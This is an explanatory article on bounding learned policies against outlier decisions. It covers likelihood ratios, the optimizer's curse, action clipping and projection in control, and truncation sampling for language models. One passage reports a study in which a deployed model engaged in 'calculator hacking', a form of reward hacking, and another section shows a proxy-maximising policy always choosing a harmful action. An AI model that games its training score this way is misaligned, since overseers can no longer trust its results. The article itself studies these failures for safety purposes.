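# Bounding learned policies to prevent outlier decisions: clipping, truncation and caps

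## Outlier decisions and the places a bound can be put

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Programmers write some policies by hand. Others are learned through training, in which an algorithm tries actions, scores them, and makes high-scoring actions more probable. Robot controllers, trading programs and chatbots can all use learned policies. An outlier decision is one that is rare under ordinary behaviour but has a large enough effect to dominate the average result, such as one order in ten thousand that bankrupts a trading firm. Training improves the average score, and most tests also measure an average, so neither gives much protection against outlier decisions.

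Bounding a policy means putting a fixed limit on how it trains or acts. Engineers can limit the size of the actions a controller executes, remove unlikely words from a language model's choices, restrict how far one training step can move the policy, or cap how far the finished policy can depart from one that people already trust. Whether a limit stops an outlier depends on where the outlier comes from.

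### Terms

The *state* is the situation in which the policy chooses, and the *action* is what it chooses. For a self-driving car, the state is the camera images and the current speed, and an action is a steering angle. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After "The capital of France is", the policy might give "Paris" a probability of 0.97 and spread the remaining 0.03 over all the other tokens.

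A *reward* is a numerical grade for an action or a whole run of actions, such as 1 for a won chess game and 0 for a lost one. The *true reward* measures what the designers care about, but they can seldom compute it. They therefore train or select on a *proxy reward*, a score that approximates the true one. For example, they might count the tests a program passes when they care about whether it works. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adds that the "true" reward used in practice is often an approximation too, such as expert review or an independently written set of tests.

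The *trusted policy* is the one whose behaviour people accept as safe enough and measure departures from. Papers also call it the base, reference or safe policy. For a chatbot, it is usually the model before reinforcement learning, the training stage that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability a new policy gives an action, divided by the probability an older or trusted policy gives it. If the trusted policy uses a phrase one time in 100 and the new policy uses it one time in 20, the ratio is 5.

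The *KL divergence* turns these ratios into a single distance. It is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. With π for the new policy and π₀ for the trusted one, in a single state, it has the form that Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give for any two distributions:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

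If the trusted policy gives two replies a probability of 0.5 each and the new policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. The divergence averages the log ratio over the new policy's actions, so a large ratio on a rare action adds little. An action whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand has a ratio of 1,000 but adds only about 0.007.

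### The three-action example

One state and three actions are enough to show the problem.

| Action | Probability under the trusted policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Good | 0.099 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmful | 0.001 | 10 | −H |

The true value of the trusted policy is 0.9 × 1 + 0.099 × 2 − 0.001 × H = 1.098 − 0.001H, where H is the size of the harm. When H is 100, the value is 0.998, so the harmful action lowers it by only 0.1. When H is 1,000, the value is 0.098. When H exceeds 1,098, the policy does net harm, even though it behaves acceptably 999 times in 1,000. Its average proxy reward is 1.108 in every case, so someone watching only the proxy would see no difference.

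A policy that maximises the proxy always picks the harmful action, which scores 10 on the proxy but has a true value of −H. The likelihood ratio on that action is 1,000, and the KL divergence from the trusted policy is ln 1,000, about 6.9. The best policy always picks the good action, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 10. It is worth 2, nearly double the trusted policy's value even before counting H. A bound that prevented any change to the policy would give up that gain, which is why people who set bounds argue about their size.

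### Sampling accidents

Even a policy that is exactly as its designers left it will sometimes take an unlikely action. Over 1,000 decisions, the trusted policy in the example has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of taking the harmful action at least once. A test of 1,000 decisions therefore has a 37% chance of never showing the harmful action.

For language models the mismatch between test and use is far larger. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, compare evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. They give each query an elicitation probability p, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and compute the risk over n queries as

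$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

Small probabilities compound in this product until the behaviour is close to certain. They forecast the behaviour by measuring how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of test queries and extrapolating the trend. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Those are good forecasts, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for someone who has to decide whether 0.001H is tolerable. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies even rarer events, with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, for which plain sampling would take too much computation.

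In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) ran a more realistic test. They took real past conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the rates later observed among users. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was calculator hacking, with 1.7 cases predicted per 100,000 and 35.2 observed. The team attributes the gap mostly to differences between the simulated and real environments. Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking, which exploits the score used in training. The sources of outliers therefore overlap here, because optimisation can create a behaviour that users then see only in rare samples.

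### Estimation outliers

A training algorithm uses a finite batch of sampled actions to estimate how to change the policy's probabilities, so one unusual sample can change the estimate substantially. This risk is greatest when the algorithm reuses actions sampled from an older policy and corrects for the difference between the policies by weighting each action by its likelihood ratio.

Suppose a candidate policy picks the harmful action with probability 0.1, the good one with 0.099 and the ordinary one with 0.801. Its average proxy reward is very nearly 2. If we estimate that average from a batch of 100 actions drawn by the trusted policy, about nine batches in ten contain no harmful action and give an estimate near 1. Most of the others contain exactly one, which has a ratio of 100 and a reward of 10 and raises the estimate to about 11. The estimates average out to the correct value over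 many batches, but nearly every individual estimate is far from it.

The same arithmetic appears in language-model training. *SimpleTIR*, a 2025 work on models that call tools over several turns, traces spikes in the gradient (the vector of parameter changes that training computes) to tokens with a minute probability under the old policy. That probability is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, so a slight change in the new policy can make the ratio very large. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) derives the size of one token's gradient on the model's raw output scores in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*. The size is 2|w|(1 − π), where π is the token's current probability and w is its likelihood ratio times how much better than average the response scored. At equal w, a token with probability 0.01 has a gradient 99 times as large as one with probability 0.99. *What are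 Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) also measured larger gradients from low-probability tokens. Tokens with probability below 0.2, taken alone, gave a gradient 409% as long as the full one, compared with 50% for tokens above 0.8.

The Qwen team tried discarding rare samples while training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. When the model generated training answers, it could choose only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Performance dropped substantially, and stricter filters did worse. The model evidently learns much from rare tokens, so a bound at this point has to limit a sample's influence without discarding everything unusual.

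### Optimised outliers

The proxy maximiser in the three-action example takes the harmful action every time, because selecting by score favours actions whose scores are too high.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, gave the statistical core of this its name. Estimate the value of several options, choose the one with the highest estimate, and on average the choice will turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The top of a ranking collects lucky errors. For three options of equal worth, scored with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, the winner's score is 0.85 too high on average. For 30 options the excess is 2.04, by the table in Gwern, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. For larger numbers there is a close approximation from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value,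 standard deviation, and probability density function*:

$$(0.2069\,\ln\ln n + 0.942)^4$$

With 1,000 options it gives about 3.2, and with a million about 4.9.

An inflated score is harmless by itself. If the options are equally good, it makes no difference which one wins. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes the general point that regret, the shortfall from the best option, depends only on which option someone picks, not on its estimated value. The inflation also shrinks when the options differ. In the 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler put it at 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. At three units apart, the option with the top score is the best one 98% of the time.

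Choosing the option with the highest score becomes harmful when some scores are noisier than others. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a blog post by titotal, simulates 30 charities with equally spread true effects, half of them scored with four times as much error. The highest estimate came from the noisier half 93% of the time and was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring that half saved nearly twice as many lives. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) proves that choosing the largest estimate can be arbitrarily worse than the best rule, even after subtracting a fixed multiple of each option's noise.

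Learned policies routinely face this uneven noise, because a proxy is least reliable where its makers had least data, and they have least data on actions the trusted policy rarely takes. If people grade 1,000 decisions by the trusted policy in the example, there is a 37% chance that they never see a harmful one, and the proxy's score for such a decision is then a guess. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the gain a model predicts for the optimised choice is wholly illusory, even though the model is accurate and calibrated on randomised data, with separate samples for fitting and checking. Repeated selection can make this worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a proposed change that lowers performance by e, measured with noise of standard deviation e. If the change is accepted only when it measures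 as an improvement, it is accepted 16% of the time, and in those cases it shows an average gain of 0.53e but causes a real loss of e.

How far selection can go before it stops helping depends on the distribution of the errors. Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy as true reward plus an independent error, keep only outcomes whose proxy value exceeds a threshold, and then raise the threshold. If extreme errors become rare fast enough, true reward rises without limit, provided it has no ceiling. If the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential rate, and true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, true reward falls back to its level without selection. They concede that independence seems to fail in practice. It fails in the three-action example, where the worst action has the largest error, so true reward ends at −H instead of returning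 to its level without selection.

Moderate selection can still be well worthwhile. Wahi gives an example with five outputs, the rarest of which is poor but scores highest. As n grows, taking the best-scoring of n draws first raises true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10. A bound is meant to stop selection somewhere near that peak, even though the curve can't be observed.

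### Where a bound can go

A bound that handles one source of outliers can be useless against another. Truncation sets the probability of some actions to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Dropping every action with probability below 0.01 removes the harmful action from the trusted policy, which is then worth 1.099 whatever the value of H. The same rule doesn't change the proxy maximiser, because the harmful action is the only one it takes.

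Limits on training have a different gap, which is that small changes can accumulate over many updates. Methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) restrain how much one sample can change the policy in a single update. But if each update could raise a probability by at most a fifth of its current value, 38 updates could still raise the probability of the harmful action from 0.001 to 1.

A ratio cap, which limits the likelihood ratio of each action separately, does prevent that drift when the ratio is measured against a fixed trusted policy. One way to enforce the cap is a quantilizer, which samples from the best-scoring fraction of the trusted policy's actions. With a cap of 5, the harmful action's probability can never exceed 0.005. The cap does not protect against faults that are already common in the trusted policy. In a variant of Wahi's example, the proxy overrates an output that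 the trusted policy gives half the time. Even if the learned policy always gave that output and true reward fell to zero, the ratio would be only 2, below the cap of 5.

In the table, clipping means replacing a value outside an interval by the nearest end of the interval.

| Place of the bound | What it limits | What it leaves free | Outliers it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed action | The size of each action, usually by clipping | Harmful actions inside the interval; many small actions that add up | Any source, if harm grows with the size of the action |
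| Token choice | Which tokens can appear, by truncation | Harmful text made of likely tokens; whatever training has made likely | Sampling accidents |
| Training update | The influence of one sample or one step | Drift over many steps; errors in the proxy | Estimation outliers |
| Departure from a trusted policy | How much likelier each action can become (ratio cap), or the average departure (KL divergence) | The trusted policy's own faults; harm too large even at the permitted probability | Optimised outliers |

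## Limiting the size of actions in control tasks

A motor controller selects a torque from a continuous range. Many learned controllers use a Gaussian policy, in which a neural network outputs a mean and a standard deviation and the controller draws its action from that normal distribution. The distribution is unbounded, so it will occasionally produce a torque far larger than usual. Training can also move the mean to an extreme value. A limit on the executed action handles both cases because it applies after the action is drawn.

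### Clipping

If u is the sampled action and α and β are the lower and upper limits, the machine executes

$$\text{clip}(u,\alpha,\beta)=\max(\min(u,\beta),\alpha)$$

If a Gaussian policy has mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.5, and actions are limited to between −1 and 1, the upper limit is only 0.2 standard deviations above the mean. About 42% of the samples exceed it, and the machine executes 1 for all of them. Fewer than one in 10,000 falls below −1.

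Clipping limits the size of the action at every step, and setting the limit requires knowing only the largest action the machine can withstand. Clipping is therefore the natural choice when a single action can be large enough to cause harm, such as a torque that would strip a gear.

Truncation would spread the 42% over the interior of the interval instead of piling it on the end. Fujita and Maeda (2018) point out in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* that a clipped Gaussian can learn to use the limit often just by moving its mean outwards. A truncated Gaussian, or a beta distribution (which is defined only on a finite interval), has to become nearly deterministic to do the same. Clipping suits tasks that often call for full force, while a bounded distribution is better when full force should be rare.

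### How clipping adds noise to training

A policy-gradient algorithm estimates how to change the policy by averaging one term per sampled action:

$$Q(s,u)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u\mid s)$$

Here θ is the policy's parameters, and Q(s,u) is the total reward expected after action u in state s. The second factor is the direction of change in θ that makes u more probable. Implementations commonly use the sampled action in this formula even when the machine executed the clipped one. For example, the software library Stable-Baselines3 clips only the copy of the action that it passes to the environment, as He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*.

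In the example, the derivative of log π with respect to the mean is (u − 0.9)/0.25. A sample of 1 gives 0.4 and a sample of 1.9 gives 4. Both samples lead to the same executed action and the same expected reward, so the tenfold difference in how hard they push the mean is pure noise.

Fujita and Maeda remove it by giving every sample beyond a limit the same gradient. They replace log π(u|s) with

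$$\begin{cases}\log \Pi_\theta(\alpha\mid s) & u\le\alpha\\ \log \pi_\theta(u\mid s) & \alpha<u<\beta\\ \log\left(1-\Pi_\theta(\beta\mid s)\right) & u\ge\beta\end{cases}$$

where Π is the cumulative probability, the chance that a sample falls at or below a given value. Every sample above 1 in the example now contributes 1.86, which is the average of the contributions it replaces. The two agree because averaging the gradient over the tail gives the gradient of the tail's total probability:

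$$\int_\beta^\infty \pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\,du=\nabla_\theta\int_\beta^\infty \pi_\theta\,du=\nabla_\theta\left(1-\Pi_\theta(\beta)\right)$$

The corrected estimate therefore has the same expected value as the old one but a lower variance. If the reward is 1 at the upper limit and 0 elsewhere, the variance of one sample's contribution drops from 1.38 to 0.84. The method assumes that the reward depends only on the executed action and that the policy samples each component of the action independently.

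In 2018 Fujita and Maeda tested the correction on ten simulated control tasks, with 50 training runs for each combination of task, algorithm and estimator. In the text they report a significant improvement on three tasks with PPO and on seven with TRPO (trust region policy optimisation, which limits the KL divergence of each update). Their results table instead shows seven for PPO and four for TRPO at the same threshold, which fits better with their remark that the choice of estimator affected PPO more. On a simulated humanoid trained for ten million steps, PPO scored 17% higher with the correction. On a toy problem the benefit shrank when samples rarely crossed the limits, and it nearly vanished with batches of 100. The correction was slow to catch on, and *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (2023) still describes it as "less-frequently used". It is most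 worth adding when batches are small and many samples are clipped.

### Squashing

Squashing passes the sample through a smooth bounded function, usually tanh, which rises from −1 to 1 without reaching either. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic* (2020) gives the form for any interval:

$$a=\frac{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}{2}\tanh(u)+\frac{a_{\max}+a_{\min}}{2}$$

With limits of −1 and 1, this is tanh(u). The example policy then has a median action of 0.72, and none of its actions are exactly at the limit. Of its actions, 13% exceed 0.9, compared with 50% under clipping.

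Because tanh compresses the ends of the range, it changes the probability density of each action. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) gives the correction, with μ for the Gaussian density and i running over the components of the action:

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)=\log\mu(u\mid s)-\sum_i\log\left(1-\tanh^2(u_i)\right)$$

The correction matters in soft actor-critic, which rewards the policy for staying random and so needs the density of the executed action. The correction cancels in a likelihood ratio, as He and colleagues show, because actions from the old and new policies pass through the same function.

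Squashing actions with tanh suits algorithms that improve the policy by differentiating through the executed action. Tanh always has some slope, whereas a hard clip has zero slope beyond the limit and so provides no gradient there. But the slope of tanh can be tiny, and at u = 3 it is only 0.01. *FastDSAC* (2026), a method for humanoid locomotion, avoids tanh for this reason and uses a plain Gaussian with a bounded mean. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (2025) compared tanh with a truncated Gaussian on four hard dog and humanoid tasks and found the truncated Gaussian more stable. In a variant that learned one extra parameter, training with tanh collapsed as actions approached the limits.

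### Limits that change with the state

A fixed limit has to suit every state, but a steering angle that is harmless in a car park can be deadly on a motorway. De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen, in *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, let the policy choose a normalised action ã between −1 and 1, then rescale it to limits computed from the current state:

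$$a=a_l(s)+\frac{a_u(s)-a_l(s)}{2}\,(\tilde a+1)$$

Rescaling the policy's output linearly to fit the limits compresses its distribution instead of cutting it off, so narrower limits don't create a spike at the ends. However, the same output then gives different actions in states with different limits. With limits of −2 and 5, for example, an output of 0, the middle of its range, gives an action of 1.5. Where an action of zero matters, as when it keeps the wheels straight, the mapping can use two linear pieces that meet at a fixed point, so that 0 always gives 0.

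In tests on a simulated three-lane highway, the policy set the car's desired speed and lateral position. The limits were a safe maximum speed and a safe range of positions, calculated under worst-case assumptions. Across ten training runs, the bounded policies never crashed, even at the start of training, and they converged after about 200,000 steps. Unbounded policies took about 800,000 steps to converge and never eliminated crashes entirely.

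Much of that safety comes from the rules that set the limits. In another of their experiments, a policy balances a pendulum with torques between −2 and 2. When the pendulum is near the top and moving fast in one direction, the designer's rule narrows the range to between 1.9 and 2, so the rule effectively determines the torque. State-dependent limits are a good choice when an engineer can specify a safe interval for each state and the machine can compute it quickly.

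### Projection onto a safe set

Some constraints tie several parts of an action together. Two motors might each be allowed full power, but not both at once. Projection handles this by replacing the proposed action u with the nearest member of a safe set A(s):

$$a=\arg\min_{a'\in A(s)}\tfrac12\lVert a'-u\rVert^2$$

Clipping is the special case in which each component has its own fixed interval.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, built an early version that they call a safety layer. It limits a measured quantity c, such as a temperature, to a maximum C. A neural network learns a vector g(s) that predicts how the action changes c over one step:

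$$c(s')\approx c(s)+g(s)^\top a$$

If at most one constraint binds at a time, the projection needs only a few lines of arithmetic:

$$a=u-\lambda\,g(s),\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{g(s)^\top u+c(s)-C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right)$$

Suppose the action turns down a data centre's cooling, the temperature is 24 °C, the maximum is 25 °C and g is 2. A proposed action of 0.9 would raise the temperature to 25.8 °C. The formula gives λ = 0.2 and reduces the action to 0.5, which raises the temperature to 25 °C.

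Dalal and colleagues trained the safety layer's prediction model on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. In four simulated tasks, which involved steering a ball or a spaceship between walls, the safety layer prevented every violation in all ten training runs of each task. Penalising the policy for approaching the walls left many violations. These experiments do not prove that the layer will always prevent violations, and the quality of the logged data matters. When Dalal and colleagues held one random action fixed through each episode, the predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well, so low prediction error is a poor test of such a layer.

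Projection can also obstruct learning when it sends many unsafe actions to the same point on the boundary, as clipping does with 1.1 and 1.9. These actions all earn the same reward, so the gradient gives no direction back towards the safe set. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues analyse this problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), and *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that it can leave optimisation stuck indefinitely. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, which teaches the policy to propose safe actions.

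The projection can be treated as part of the environment or as part of the policy. If it is part of the policy, the algorithm differentiates through it. Markgraf and colleagues compared the two approaches on four tasks, including balancing a quadrotor and managing a building's energy. For deterministic policies, differentiating through the projection worked as well as or better than treating it as part of the environment once they had added a suitable remedy, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computation. Treating the projection as part of the environment is therefore the sensible starting point.

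### Choices that pile up at the limit

He and colleagues trained a simulated leg with 80 muscles to walk, using PPO and a clipped Gaussian policy. The policy put 89% of its muscle commands within 5% of a limit. Removing the policy's randomness lowered this only to 84%, because 82% of the Gaussian means lay outside the permitted interval.

The entropy bonus, a reward for randomness that keeps a policy exploring, is part of the explanation. If the program computes the bonus before bounding the action, widening the Gaussian always increases it, and moving the mean far outside the limits doesn't reduce it. If the program uses the executed action instead, the bonus falls when actions cluster near a limit, which pulls the mean inwards.

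| Policy | Commands near a limit | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped Gaussian, bonus before bounding | 89% | 12,389 |
| Tanh, bonus before bounding | 71% | 13,829 |
| Tanh, no bonus | 30% | 16,011 |
| Tanh, bonus on the executed action | 19% | 15,539 |
| Beta distribution | 15% | 13,698 |

The three tanh rows come from a matched comparison, so their returns are the safest to compare. Switching to tanh doesn't fix the crowding by itself. Fixing it lowered the return slightly on this task, but on a second task, in which a simulated dog learns to stand, the bonus on the executed action gave the best return of the three, 594 compared with 464 for no bonus.

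Extreme actions are sometimes correct. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain why using a result from control theory. If actions carry no penalty and enter the equations of motion linearly, the best action generally lies at one limit or the other, because a linear function over an interval is largest at an end. They replaced Gaussian policies with policies that could choose only the two extremes, and performance was generally about as good. On real hardware, however, constant switching between extremes wears out parts and wastes energy. Penalties on large actions reduce the switching, but they also made Gaussian policies explore less.

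The largest action a limit permits may become the one the policy usually takes. If the policy will apply the maximum torque at every step, a torque that the joint can bear only once an hour is too high a limit. Projection doesn't prevent this, because it moves out-of-range actions onto the boundary. Rescaling actions to state-dependent limits avoids the spike that clipping creates at the boundary, but the policy can still learn to favour the ends of the range.

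### Limits that exclude the best action

A car travelling at 20 metres per second stops in 25 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s². If a designer caps braking at 4 m/s² to prevent dangerous sudden stops, the car needs 50 metres. It would then hit an obstacle 30 metres away that the uncapped policy could have avoided.

A state-dependent limit can allow hard braking only when the sensors detect something in the way. But if a driver can steer around an obstacle on either the left or the right, a single interval that contains both safe choices also contains driving straight into it. De Cooman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method. Projection as Markgraf and colleagues define it has the same limitation, because they assume a convex safe set, meaning one that contains every point between any two of its members. In practice, designers use a convex set that fits inside the true safe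 set, but this smaller set can leave out the best action.

### Small actions that end badly

Suppose the same car, still limited to 4 m/s² in either direction, accelerates gently towards a wall. No single action is large. A check that predicts only a tenth of a second ahead doesn't detect the collision until the wall is 2 metres away, but the car needs 50 metres to stop.

Dalal and colleagues allow for inertia by leaving a margin. Their ball must stay between 0 and 1, but the safety layer starts correcting once the ball leaves the range from 0.1 to 0.9. This works when a few steps can undo a mistake, and they restrict their method to such systems. A state-dependent limit can do better if it includes the stopping distance. For the car, it would keep the speed below √(2 × 4 × d), where d is the distance to the wall in metres. This requires a reliable measurement of d and a correct figure for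 the braking deceleration. On ice that allows a deceleration of only 2 m/s², a car obeying the rule would still hit the wall.

Markgraf and colleagues include an action in the safe set only if some policy could satisfy the constraints at every later step. For the pendulum and the quadrotor, they compute this set from a region of states that a controller can keep the system inside despite disturbances. This requires a model of the system and bounds on the disturbances. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a backup policy and projects actions onto those from which that policy can keep the system safe, so the designer has to supply or find a backup policy that works.

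Where no such model exists, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains a function to predict whether the system will stay safe over a fixed number of steps, adds a safety margin, and uses the prediction to correct actions. This method requires less from the designer but gives a weaker guarantee. Like a proxy reward, the prediction is least reliable where data were scarce, and it doesn't cover dangers beyond its horizon.

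## Cutting off unlikely tokens when generating text

A language model gives every token a probability, so the usual bound on generated text is a limit on how unlikely a token may be. Tokens have no size that could be clipped like a torque, and one wrong word in a command can do more damage than a page of nonsense. Before each draw, a truncation rule removes the least likely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

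### How rare tokens add up

A vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens or more, and most of them don't fit at any given point in a text. Each of these unsuitable tokens has a tiny probability, but their combined probability can be significant. If they hold 1% of the probability at every step, a 500-token text will contain at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Reducing that to 1% would require lowering their combined probability to about 0.002% per step.

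One bad token can lead to others, because the model conditions every later token on the text so far. For example, a wrong digit in the second line of a calculation becomes an input to the third. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) includes two answers by Llama-3.1-8B that open with sensible reasoning about a business question, become incoherent partway through, and continue as unrelated words until they reach the length limit. Both come from a setting that makes rare tokens more likely than usual.

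### The rules

A language model gives each token i a score lᵢ, called a logit. The program that generates text turns the logits into probabilities using a temperature T:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(l_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(l_j/T)}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's own distribution unchanged. Higher temperatures flatten it, which makes the text more varied and rare tokens more frequent. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

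A truncation rule chooses a set A of tokens to keep and samples from

$$q_i=\frac{p_i}{\sum_{j\in A}p_j}\ \text{ for } i\in A,\qquad q_i=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

The common rules differ only in how they choose A. In the table, p₍₁₎ is the largest probability, p₍₂₎ is the next largest, and so on. The largest logit is l₍₁₎, and σ is the standard deviation of all the logits.

| Rule | Keeps token i if |
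|---|---|
| Top-k | it is among the k most likely |
| Top-p (nucleus) | its rank is at most the smallest r for which $p_{(1)}+\dots+p_{(r)}\ge p$ |
| Min-p | $p_i\ge m\,p_{(1)}$ |
| Epsilon | $p_i>\varepsilon$ |
| Top-nσ | $l_i\ge l_{(1)}-n\sigma$ |

Top-k keeps the same number of tokens however certain the model is, while the other rules adjust the number. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of the epsilon floor that keeps the most likely token when no token passes.

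Fan and colleagues introduced top-k in 2018 for generating stories. Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p in 2020. In 2022 Hewitt, Manning and Liang proposed epsilon sampling and a variant, eta sampling, which adjusts the minimum probability according to how spread out the distribution is. They described truncation as "desmoothing" because it removes the small probability that a model spreads over unsuitable tokens. Min-p and top-nσ both date from 2024.

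Truncation guarantees only that a removed token cannot appear at that step. The kept tokens all become more likely by the same factor. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) explains why their relative probabilities don't change. Ordinary sampling maximises the expected score plus a bonus for randomness, and truncation adds only a hard constraint on which tokens may have any probability. Under top-p at 0.9, the kept tokens hold at least 90% of the original probability, so truncation makes each one at most 1.11 times as likely. These ratios multiply across tokens, so the limit is too loose to be useful for a long text.

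### Temperature first or truncation first

If five tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.02, top-p at 0.9 keeps the first three, because the first two sum to only 0.8 and the first three sum to 0.95. Min-p at 0.1 keeps the same three, because it sets a floor of 0.05, which is 0.1 times the highest probability.

Applying a temperature of 2 first replaces each probability with its square root and rescales, which gives about 0.36, 0.28, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.07. The first three now sum to only 0.84, so top-p keeps a fourth token. The min-p floor falls to 0.036, so all five tokens pass.

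| Rule | Tokens kept at temperature 1 | Tokens kept after a temperature of 2 | Resulting chance of one of the two rarest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 5 | 5 | 16% |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| Min-p, m = 0.1 | 3 | 5 | 16% |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.05 | 3 | 5 | 16% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If the program truncates before applying the temperature, every rule in the table keeps three tokens and the two rarest never appear. The same settings can therefore give a tight bound in one program and none in another. The widely used program llama.cpp truncates first by default. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which introduced min-p, describes the opposite order for the libraries Transformers and vLLM.

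If temperature T is applied before min-p with a setting of m, a token is kept when its original probability is at least mᵀ times the largest original probability. A setting of 0.1 therefore acts like 0.01 at a temperature of 2 and like 0.001 at a temperature of 3. Keeping the original cutoff of 0.1 at a temperature of 2 requires a setting of √0.1, or about 0.32. This fits the advice of Nguyen and colleagues to use values of 0.5 or more at very high temperatures.

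Limiting which tokens a model can choose doesn't preserve their original probabilities. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, a model completes a sentence about a rainbow, with a 98.3% probability for "light" and 1.3% for "sunlight". At a temperature of 3, min-p removes every token except these two, but the probability of "sunlight" rises to 19.1%. In the same case, top-p also keeps "moisture".

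### When truncation helps

La Rosa tested thirteen open-weight models, with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, on GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions with ten options). Each model answered 50 questions per task three times at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Ten of the models also ran with four truncation rules, two of them in both orders. Deployed systems mostly default to temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, so 1.3 is slightly above the usual range.

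Without truncation, six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10. In those six, the share of outputs that hit the length limit or never stated a readable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, but the models didn't give more wrong answers. This would be expected if bad tokens accumulate until the text becomes incoherent. Answer length also mattered. When La Rosa raised the temperature further on three models, each collapsed earlier on MMLU-Pro, where answers are about twice as long.

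Llama-3.1-8B lost the most of the models that ran with truncation. Its MMLU-Pro accuracy, averaged over versions stored at different precisions, was as follows.

| Rule | Temperature 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 47.8% | 39.7% | 7.0% |
| Top-p 0.95, after temperature | 51.3% | 46.0% | 16.0% |
| Top-p 0.95, before temperature | 50.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Top-k 40 | 51.2% | 43.3% | 26.8% |
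| Min-p 0.05, after temperature | 51.2% | 50.8% | 39.5% |
| Min-p 0.05, before temperature | 51.2% | 50.2% | 43.5% |
| Top-nσ 1.0 | 51.0% | 50.5% | 48.8% |

The settings are not equally strict, so the table can't be used to rank the rules. But it does show that order matters, since at a temperature of 1.3, top-p recovered 22 more points when it was applied before temperature scaling than after.

On the six steadier models tested with truncation, no rule clearly beat plain sampling at temperature 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points. The test used so few questions that it could have missed a gain, and La Rosa puts the upper confidence bound on the largest gain at 9 points. The models ran with extended reasoning off, so results may differ with longer chains of thought. In a 25-question check with reasoning on, a model whose score had barely changed with temperature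 lost 10 points on MMLU-Pro.

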